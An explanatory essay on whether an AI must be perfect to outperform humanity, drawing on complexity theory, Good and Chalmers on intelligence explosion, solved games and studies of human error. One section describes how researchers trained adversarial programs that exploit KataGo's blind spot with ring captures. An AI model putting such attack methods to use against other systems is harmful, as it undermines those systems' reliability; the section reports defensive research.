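# Whether an AI must be perfect to exceed collective human intelligence, and what limits on algorithms would imply

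## The argument and the terms it depends on

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence that does much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who debate whether such a system is possible often rely on the argument that human thinking is far from optimal, so a machine could surpass humanity without thinking perfectly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017) made this point in passing in *P=?NP*. He wrote that robots would not need a fast method for every hard problem to defeat humanity. They would need to be smarter than people and to have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that a billion years of evolution gave humans. A heuristic is a method that usually finds a good answer quickly but does not guarantee that the answer is the best one or even correct.

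The remark comes from a survey of P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly by a general method. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no. Aaronson's point was that a negative answer would settle little about AI, since the limitation would apply to all classical digital computation and plausibly to human brains as well. The essayist Gwern quotes him in *Complexity no Bar to AI* against critics who infer from the theory of computation that AI can never get far ahead of people. The remark does answer that inference, because a limit shared by AI and people cannot by itself show that they will end up equally capable. But it is no evidence that much better heuristics exist, or that anyone can build a machine that has them.

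### Humanity, the machine and the optimum

Let T be a task with a score, averaged over many attempts to cancel out luck. H(T) is humanity's performance on T, meaning what people achieve together with their institutions, tools, records and time. "Collective human intelligence" refers to H(T), which can far exceed what any one person can do, as in designing and building an airliner. A(T) is the AI system's performance on T. O(T,R) is the optimum, the best result that any method could reach on T with resources R, meaning computation, data and time.

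Exceeding humanity requires A(T) > H(T), while perfection requires A(T) = O(T,R). No system can score above the optimum for its own budget, so A(T) ≤ O(T,R). A system that scores between H(T) and O(T,R) therefore exceeds humanity without being perfect.

Perfection is neither necessary nor sufficient for exceeding humanity, because O depends on R. Suppose a program is allowed to read one thermometer and perform a hundred additions before forecasting tomorrow's rain. It could extract everything that one reading implies about the weather, which would make it optimal for its budget, and a national weather service with satellites would still beat it easily. A program with a vast budget could waste most of it and still beat the weather service. R should include data for a similar reason. Learners differ in sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience they need to reach a given level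 of skill, and a machine that wins after a million times as much practice may lose when both sides get the same amount.

Headroom is the distance between human performance and the optimum, O(T,R) − H(T). When it is positive, the share of it that a machine captures is

f = (A(T) − H(T)) / (O(T,R) − H(T)).

A machine exceeds humanity when f is above zero and is perfect when f = 1. Suppose humanity scores 60 and the optimum is 90. A machine that scores 66 exceeds humanity even though it closes only a fifth of the gap (f = 0.2). If the optimum were 61, a perfect machine would gain only one point. f is negative when a machine does worse than people, which can happen even on a task with enormous room for improvement.

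The ceiling on a task is the highest performance any system could reach using as many resources as physics allows. A ceiling can also apply across tasks, but defining it requires a way to combine scores on very different things.

### The premises

With these terms the argument needs four premises.

1. Humanity falls short of the optimum: H(T) < O(T,R) for some budget R that machines can have.
2. The gap is large enough to matter.
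3. Machines can reach part of it: someone can build a system with A(T) > H(T).
4. All this holds, for one and the same system, on enough tasks to count as superintelligence relative to humanity together.

If all four are true, an AI can exceed collective human intelligence without being optimal at anything.

Exceeding humanity (A > H) does not entail reaching the optimum (A = O), so any objection of the form "no machine can be perfect" fails. Premise 3 entails premise 1, since a system that beats humanity while staying at or below the optimum proves that the optimum lies above humanity. The converse does not hold, because a task could have a great deal of headroom without anyone ever finding a method that uses it. These points follow from logic alone, but everything else in the list needs evidence, task by task.

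Popular versions tend to give reasons for premise 1 and then assume premise 3 without arguing for it. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay, attributes the human level to accidents of biology rather than a natural plateau: neurons fire slowly, and a skull has to fit through the birth canal. Axons carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, and a machine can transmit them about four million times faster. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, adds that evolution cannot plan ahead, so humans are just the first generally intelligent design that worked. Both are good reasons to doubt that an individual brain is the best possible thinker. They bear less on H(T), because humanity together got around the size of the skull long ago, with writing, the division of labour and computers. Speed and size also enter the argument through R. They raise the optimum for the machine's budget,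 but whether its actual performance also rises depends on the task and on whether anyone has a method that turns more computation into better answers.

Premise 4 is unclear about the order of its quantifiers. "For every task there is a machine that beats humanity at it" is a much weaker claim than "there is a machine that beats humanity at nearly every task". A thousand specialised programs, each with its own budget and training, could make the first claim true, but the second requires one system, or one organised collection of systems, that has all of these skills or can acquire them from a shared budget.

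### From the cost of a task to a limit on performance

A bound is a proven or estimated limit. The bounds that computer scientists prove are mostly about cost: they give a number of steps below which no method can do the job. The argument is about performance, so such a result needs converting. Suppose every method needs at least c(q) steps to reach quality q, and c(q) rises with q. Then a system with a budget of R steps cannot reach any quality whose price is above R:

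O(T,R) ≤ the highest q for which c(q) ≤ R.

In this way a lower bound on the cost of a task becomes an upper bound on what a fixed budget can achieve.

The limits on sorting a list are easy to calculate. Suppose a method can learn about the list only by comparing two items at a time. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k starting orders. But n items can be arranged in n! orders (the product of all whole numbers up to n), and a method that always succeeds must distinguish all of them, so it needs 2^k ≥ n!. This inequality sets the minimum work for a list of a given length, so 10 items require at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. It also limits what a method can achieve with a fixed amount of work, so no method can guarantee to sort more than 167 items with 1,000 comparisons.

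The same example shows how easily one can overstate a bound. The limit holds only for methods that sort by comparing pairs of items. As Gwern notes, a program can instead file numbers or strings by their digits or characters, and its running time then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

How steeply the required resources rise with performance also matters. If each extra unit of performance doubles the resources needed, a thousand times more resources adds only about ten units. If the resources needed grow with the square of performance, the same increase multiplies performance by about 32. When requirements rise steeply, a huge advantage in resources therefore yields a modest advantage in results. This seriously challenges premise 2 but does not yet refute it, because humanity faces the same requirements and the curve does not determine where humanity falls on it. Theorems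 about growth rates also leave out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, which can differ by several factors of ten between two agents subject to the same theorem.

Many of the best-known results are about a problem's hardest instances. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. People face NP-hard problems all the time, for instance in scheduling, and they manage by solving special cases or by using approximations, which are near-optimal answers that take far less computation to find. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, observes that asking explicitly for optimal solutions often leads to the hard instances. If he is right, hardness is mainly an obstacle to achieving A = O, which the argument doesn't require. The opposing case is that heuristics have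 limits too. According to *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), there will be classes of problems that even a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well, even approximately. That may be so, but humans will also do badly on such problems. How much this weakens the argument depends on how many of the tasks people care about fall into these classes, and on whether H(T) is already close to the best achievable performance on them.

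### Good and Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He expected the first such machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

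Good compares the machine with any one person, however clever, but his conclusion, that the intelligence of man would be left far behind, sounds like a claim about the species. He did not argue for the step from one to the other in that passage. In practice, large teams design machines with the help of laboratories, suppliers and decades of written results, so a machine that beats every individual designer might still be slower than the industry. Many copies of it might not be, but that is a further claim about how copies work together.

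In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's passage into an explicit argument in stages, from human-level AI to AI above the human level and then to AI far above it. He also listed obstacles that could stop this progression, including three kinds he called structural: humans may already be at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence; higher levels may exist that humans are unable to build; or each improvement may lead to a smaller one. The first would make premise 1 above false, and the second would make premise 3 false.

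Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may well limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to those limits. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound just recently. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves open how far human cognition is from the limits. Like the remarks about birth canals, it also concerns the evolved brain more than the civilisation that brains have built. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he considered it even more likely that people or machines would choose not to take the next step.

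He also observed that if an argument about growing intelligence succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. This matters for premise 2 because "large enough to matter" depends on the scale, whereas A > H and premise 1 hold under any rescaling that keeps the order of scores. Anyone who asserts "large enough to matter" therefore has to name units that someone cares about, such as money, lives or years of research.

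Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) answers Chalmers by distinguishing an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and considers possible bounds on the latter. Hutter also co-authored the most detailed recent treatment.

### Superintelligence measured against groups of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Concretely, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for 10 years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in less time, say by a factor of 10 or more. Systems that are superhuman in one domain, such as AlphaFold,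 DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, do not qualify.

The definition includes a date because H(T) changes over time. People become more capable with better tools and textbooks, and humanity could even match any superintelligence by first building one and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by denying people those tools. They also considered a test on which an AI counts as superintelligent once a large group of humans can add nothing to it, but decided against it, partly because it would be harder to pass. An AI could meet the definition they kept and still fall short of what humanity can do today with today's tools, which include AI. The groups in the test are hypothetical and better coordinated than most real ones, so nobody can measure their performance directly.

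The paper's four routes from AGI to ASI amount to four ways in which premise 3 could come true.

The first is to scale up computation, models and data. The relevant quantity is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold per year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for algorithmic progress (methods that give the same result with less computation), then round the product, 11.25, down. How this growth translates into performance is uncertain. They remark that adding computation alone is ineffective for NP-hard problems, where progress usually comes from good heuristics and approximations.

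A second route is a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or training method, which hardly anyone can forecast. In the third, many AGI-level agents form an organisation more capable than any of its members, as humans do in companies and research institutes. No single agent needs to exceed the human level for this to work, but nobody yet knows how well large groups of similar agents coordinate.

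The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Much depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether progress would accelerate explosively, taper off early or fall somewhere in between. The four routes can proceed at the same time, and progress on one may help the others.

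Genewein and colleagues discuss one bottleneck that would keep individual machines near the human level. Current systems learn mainly from human text, which already contains human concepts. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, all of it from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or universal gravitation to start from. If AI cannot form new concepts from raw data, each system may stay at about the level of the people it learned from, however much room there is above that level. They call this a hypothesis, and add that large groups of such systems might still exceed human collectives through speed and numbers.

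They still consider it unlikely that AI would stop at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives of AIs. AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that no computer can run, is at the far end of their scale. Below that ideal, they list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence, which affect O(T,R) in different ways.

Physics limits R itself. Signals travel no faster than light, erasing information requires a minimum of energy (Landauer's principle), computation has a maximum speed (Bremermann's limit), and a finite space with finite energy holds only so much information (the Bekenstein bound). Real time and the handling of matter are separate constraints. An experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough must be run, however long it takes. Building things uses time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot exist in a finite space. Ignorance lowers the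 optimum even with unlimited computation, because measurements have finite precision and no reasoner can use what nobody has observed. Complexity theory describes how many computational steps a given level of performance requires, although Genewein and colleagues note that many of its bounds describe the worst case and that approximate solutions often do well with far fewer steps. Logic also limits what any amount of computation can achieve. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that some questions cannot be settled within a given formal system, and the halting problem shows that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

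None of these limits is defined relative to the human level, and they may lie well above anything a practical system would reach. Genewein and colleagues concede that the limits are little help in making concrete predictions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a full human brain.

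## Games: imperfect programs that beat every human

For most tasks, nobody knows what the best possible performance is. Games are the main exception, because their rules define perfect play exactly and researchers have computed it for a few games. That makes games the clearest test of whether a program can be imperfect and still beat every human.

### What it means to solve a game

In checkers and chess, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on luck. Every position therefore has a fixed value, which is the result if neither side makes a mistake from there on. The rules determine the value of a finished game, and the value of any earlier position is the best result the player to move can force. Working backwards from finished games would give the value of the opening position if there were few enough positions to work through.

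*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the start. For instance, the first player wins Hex with perfect play, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the result from the start, and a strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

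Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers, meaning they proved that perfect play by both sides from the opening ends in a draw and found a strategy that never loses. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, so the team worked from both ends. They computed the value of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in this database. The forward search could skip most of the game, because proving that a player can at least draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, but it still examined roughly 10^14 positions.

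A program that plays perfectly in the sense of never losing can still miss wins. If its opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof that the game is a draw may not contain the winning reply, because proving the draw did not require one. Such a program may therefore win fewer games against weak opponents than an ordinary strong program does.

Poker needs a different standard, because players cannot see each other's cards and good strategies include some randomness, such as an occasional bluff. The usual measure is exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses on average, compared with perfect play, to the opponent best able to beat it. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that came very close to zero in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The program played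 against itself. For each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, then shifted towards the alternatives with the highest totals. After 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game.

To decide whether that was close enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined an opponent who knows the strategy's every weakness and plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That makes about 61 million games. Luck alone gives a single game a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime is still uncertain by

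1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game

at the 95% level they chose. The strategy's exploitability is slightly below that, so even this opponent could not show with confidence that the strategy was imperfect. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved".

### The dates

In both games, programs overtook people years before anyone had a solution. Chinook, the checkers program built by Schaeffer's team, lost a title match in 1992 to Marion Tinsley, who had lost almost no games in four decades. According to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*, Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and Chinook became champion, but an unfinished match is weak evidence of who was better. A safer date for when Chinook overtook people is 1996. By then, Schaeffer and colleagues write, the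 program was much stronger than all human players. The University of Alberta, where the team worked, announced the solution to checkers eleven years later, on 29 April 2007.

In limit hold'em, the program Polaris won the first meaningful match against professionals in 2008, seven years before the game was solved. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. Nobody has solved chess or Go. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) reports computer proofs only for boards of up to 30 points, while a standard board has 361. Its program solves the 5×5 board in 16 minutes, down from 5.25 hours, but the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the size of the board.

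In checkers and poker, programs surpassed humans, A(T) > H(T), well before they reached the best possible play, A(T) = O(T,R). In chess and Go, they surpassed humans without reaching it. These were mostly victories over individual champions, and humanity can also play as a team, as it did when Kasparov played the World over the internet. Stronger evidence comes from Gwern, who reports that by 2018 even teams of a human and a computer no longer did better at these games than the computer alone. This resembles the stricter test of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues considered and dropped, which requires that humans have nothing left to add. The claim needs a qualification in Go.

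### Measuring mistakes against perfect play

Chess is unsolved, but endings with few pieces have been solved. A tablebase lists every position with few pieces on the board and the result of perfect play from each. Programmers build it by working backwards from checkmate, much as Schaeffer's team worked backwards to build its checkers database. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the first free tablebase to cover every position with seven pieces. A program can play these positions perfectly just by looking up its moves.

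Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to find human mistakes. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the result the player could force, for example by turning a win into a draw. From about a million games between the world's strongest players, they extracted 880,000 positions with at most six pieces, excluding lost positions, where no blunder is possible. They also took 24.6 million positions from fast amateur games online. Even the best players blundered at a measurable rate in endings that chess textbooks cover at length. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock.

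Other evidence of human error in chess relies on engines, the programs that play the full game. Gwern quotes Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over*, which says that top grandmasters are doing well if they choose the same move as the engine Rybka 55% of the time. The other 45% are not all mistakes. Anderson and colleagues point out that an engine may prefer one move when another leads to the same result, and that engines cannot guarantee their preferences are right. The tablebase gives a stricter count of mistakes, but only for the last part of the game.

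Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, applied the same test to the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. They gave it every three- and four-piece position in which the choice of move could change the result, excluding trivial endings. With 400 search steps per move, a strong version made no mistakes with three pieces. With a king and one pawn on each side, it made 423 mistakes in 4.73 million positions, or about one in 11,000. Without search, the same network made 20,884 mistakes in those positions. More search usually helped, but in one position the program kept choosing a move that gave up a winning position until it had searched about 12,000 steps.

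The error rates are not directly comparable, because Haque and colleagues tested every such position, including many that would hardly ever occur in play, while Anderson and colleagues used positions from real games. But the engine's result alone shows that a program far stronger than any human can miss a win with four pieces on the board. Nobody can count its mistakes with 20 or 30 pieces, because the right answers are unknown.

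### From a small edge to a near-certain win

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Gwern applies this to Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 and to Komodo, probably the best engine of 2016, at 3358. The difference is 476 points, so the exponent is −1.19, 10^−1.19 is about 0.065, and the engine's expected score is 1/1.065, or 0.94.

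If every game has a winner, the engine beats Carlsen in 94% of games. He would need three wins to take a best-of-five match, so the engine would win about 99.8% of those matches. Gwern uses this to argue that a modest edge on each decision can become overwhelming over a long series of decisions.

The step from 0.94 to 99.8% is valid only if no games are drawn, because 0.94 is an average score, not a probability of winning. An engine that wins 88% of games and draws the other 12% also scores 0.94, but it fails to win a five-game match only if all five games are draws, which happens about once in 40,000 matches. Draws raise the favourite's chance of winning the match in this case, but they can lower it when the players are closely matched. A player who scores 0.55 with no draws wins 59% of five-game matches, while a player who scores 0.55 by winning one game in ten and drawing the rest wins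 only 41% and draws the other 59%. The ratings alone don't show which case applies.

The calculation also assumes that human and engine ratings share one scale. Engines earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, and people earn theirs against people, so the 476-point gap is only as reliable as that assumption. Engines are clearly stronger, but the exact odds are less certain than the formula suggests.

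### Have chess engines reached a ceiling?

In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey thinks that the ratings of the best chess engines have slowed near a limit "somewhere over 3,500". He takes this to suggest that machine intelligence may level off at some multiple of the human level. He gives no data for the figure, so it is best read as a rough indication of how high engine ratings have gone. Even if he is right about chess, that limit would be hundreds of points above Carlsen's peak rating and would not affect the argument about exceeding humanity.

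Whether there is a ceiling at all is harder to tell, because draws compress ratings. Rearranging the Elo formula gives the rating gap that a given score implies:

Ra − Rb = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)).

Suppose the better engine wins or draws every game. If half the games are draws, it scores 0.75 and leads by 191 rating points. At 90% draws it scores 0.55 and leads by 35 points, and at 98% draws it leads by 7. An engine could therefore win every decisive game and still appear almost equal to its opponent.

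The flattening may still be real. Most experts believe that chess, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it for chess. If they are right, engines that make fewer losing mistakes will draw more often, and their ratings should flatten as they approach perfect play. But frequent draws could also mean that a player can make inferior moves in chess without losing. Two engines may both play such moves and draw with each other, while a different opponent could set problems that neither can handle.

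Changing the starting position can help distinguish these explanations. Checkers tournaments already choose the first three moves at random because players find the standard start boring. Chess testers can start from lopsided openings and let each engine play both sides. If the better engine pulls ahead again, the draws from the normal starting position had hidden a real difference. If the results stay level, the evidence for a ceiling is stronger, though only against the kinds of opponent tested.

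Estimating the rating of perfect play requires assumptions about the true value of the opening position and how often today's best engine would lose to a perfect opponent. No perfect opponent exists for positions with more than seven pieces, so the loss rate has to be extrapolated, for instance from how draw rates change as engines get more time. The estimate is sensitive to this rate, since perfect play would rate 35 points above the best engine if the engine drew 90% of their games and lost the rest, but 191 points above it if the engine drew only half and lost the rest.

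Perfect players can also have different ratings. If the opening position is a draw, a player that picks at random among moves that preserve the draw is perfect by the tablebase definition, but it would draw with many weaker opponents and so have a poor rating. Another perfect player might always choose the drawing move that sets its opponent the hardest problems. Perfect play has no single Elo rating, so the scale can't measure how much room for improvement remains in chess.

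### Superhuman on average, beatable in particular positions

Go provides the best evidence that results between similar programs can hide a weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search whose depth is measured in visits, each of which examines one more continuation.

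The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the network's weights. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

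The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of such a game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

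At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but this adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it.

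People can use the trick as well. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones. With that handicap, a human professional would be practically certain to win. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that it often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

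KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, which stopped the original adversary almost completely, but further training brought the adversary's win rate back to 47%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested three defences: later versions of KataGo trained on such positions, nine rounds of training attacker and defender against each other in turn, and a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all three.

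| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more of the same training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
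| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% win rate came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Nearly all the other attacks were variations on the ring, with differences a human defender would hardly notice.

The defences did help. The adversary that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might require an impractical amount of computation. As of 2024, though, nobody had shown a Go program that a new adversary could not beat.

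"Superhuman at Go" is therefore less precise than it sounds, because the score on a task is an average, and for a game it depends on the opponents. A(T) is far above H(T) against professionals who play ordinary Go, but the same program loses most of its games against a person who knows the ring attack. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did. What people learned from their work was enough for some of them to beat the program, which had not changed. The attack also qualifies the claim that humans have nothing to add to the best programs, since an ordinary player watching the board could have seen that KataGo's ring was in danger.

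By contrast, no opponent can win more than a thousandth of a big blind per game on average against the poker program, however long they study it. Near-perfect play provides this protection, which beating everyone on average does not guarantee. The protection matters most when an opponent can choose the situation and try again many times. A system can exceed humanity without it, but people may then still find ways to win.

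### What games leave out

A game has fixed rules that everyone knows, and a small change to them can greatly alter the result. Kharma and Schintke found that on a 4×7 board Black wins all 28 points under a simple rule about repetition, but only 12 under a stricter rule that forbids recreating any earlier position. Outside games, people change laws, prices and alliances while a plan is under way. They also hide information from each other, which is rare in the board games that programs mastered first. Bowling and colleagues note that full information is far less common in real decisions than in parlour games.

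Games are also easy to simulate. KataGo could play as many practice games as its computers allowed, all under the same rules as a real game. A program that designs drugs or economic policies has no simulator that accurate, and a real trial can take years. A large advantage in computation may help much less than it does in chess when each attempt has to be made in the real world.

Finally, games end with an undisputed score. The tablebase studies could therefore define a mistake without relying on opinion, and the programs could learn from millions of results without a human judge. People disagree about what counts as a good result when running a company or choosing a research programme, and they may not learn the result for decades, if ever. The programs in these studies also each play only one game or a few, so even a perfect record at chess supports the first three premises of the argument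 only for chess. It does not show whether one system could do as well on nearly every task.

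## How far human thinking is from optimal

Outside games, nobody can list the best possible decisions and count how often people miss them. Estimates of how much better human thinking could be therefore rely on indirect evidence about how fast people think, how well they judge, how much they learn from a few examples, and whether a better brain is physically possible. Nearly all of this evidence comes from individuals, so it bears on H(T), humanity's joint performance, only where tools and institutions have not already made up for individual weaknesses.

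### Speed and working memory

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a person can take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second. This is a better measure of human speed than how often neurons fire. A neuron in the human cortex fires a few times a second on average, while an ordinary processor goes through billions of cycles, but that difference means little by itself because the brain has about 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons) working in parallel.

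One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among 2^k equally likely options carries k bits. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for very different skills. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds. A deck has 52! ≈ 2^226 possible orders, so the champion took in about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, which is about 5 bits per second. The highest estimates in their survey, for reading and for recognising objects, run from 28 to 50 bits per second.

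The senses deliver far more than that. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so behaviour uses roughly a hundred-millionth of that input. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to serial thinking. People at a party can follow only one conversation, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, but a machine need not be limited in this way. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't.

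The estimate depends on what counts as an action. Striking a key harder adds nothing to a typist's total because it doesn't change the text. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes grip, muscle coordination and correction by touch, but the measure counts only the choice of face. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that never reaches their behaviour. Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much information. In one experiment, kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes, which narrowed the range of angles they saw from 180 degrees to about 40. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log2(180/40) ≈ 2 bits.

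A more serious problem is that a rate of choosing doesn't measure how good the choices are. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits, even after three minutes of thought, and so does an engine that picks a much better move. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore good evidence that a machine could do human work faster, but only weak evidence about how much better the work could get.

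Working memory may affect quality more directly. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human cognitive limits, repeats the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate that it holds seven items, give or take two. Alex Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that writing things down solves only the storage problem. Someone who has written down 500 variables still has to consider their relationships a few at a time, and will miss any pattern that shows up only when all 500 are considered together. His example is protein folding, where thousands of parts of a molecule affect each other at once. DeepMind's AlphaFold solved it after decades of human effort with supercomputers had failed to.

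The example supports Towell on individual minds, but what it shows about humanity is less clear. Meteorologists forecast the weather using models with millions of variables, although nobody can hold them all in mind. People also built AlphaFold. Whether its success counts as humanity's or the machine's depends on which tools count as human, which is why Genewein and colleagues' test of superintelligence limits people to the technology of 2010. By that rule, people had a great deal of room to improve at protein folding but did not know how.

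### Judgement

Experts often predict less accurately than simple formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared the two on predictions about health and behaviour, such as a diagnosis or a student's future grades. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did clearly better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 65 were roughly even.

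These results show that experts fall short of the optimum, but the average gap between experts and formulas is modest, and in nearly half the studies there was hardly any. The experts may already have been close to the best prediction the data allowed, or the formulas, most of which just add up a few weighted factors, may have left out much of the useful information in the data. It is unclear which is true, because nobody knows the optimum for these tasks.

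Bail decisions offer a test with much more data. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial, based mainly on the risk that the defendant will not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program to predict that risk from about 750,000 past cases. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the team relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they see similar defendants. They started with the people lenient judges had released and had the program choose additional defendants to jail from that group, until the total number jailed matched what a strict judge would have jailed. They knew how everyone in that group had behaved after release, so they could compare the program's choices with the strict judge's.

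In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the program could reduce failures to return to court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program considered riskiest, and more than half of those released did not return to court. Judges may also care about outcomes the program did not predict, such as whether a defendant would lose a job, so some of their apparent errors may reflect different goals. The researchers checked several such goals and still found a large gain.

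Other psychologists think that this kind of comparison sets the wrong standard. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, ask which way of thinking is best for a mind with limited time and computing power. On their account, the best strategy h is the one that maximises

expected benefit(h) − expected cost of thinking(h)

among the strategies a brain can carry out. A bias can then be a price worth paying. For example, people who estimate a quantity often start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. Each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so it can be sensible to stop early, even though the answer stays too close to the starting number.

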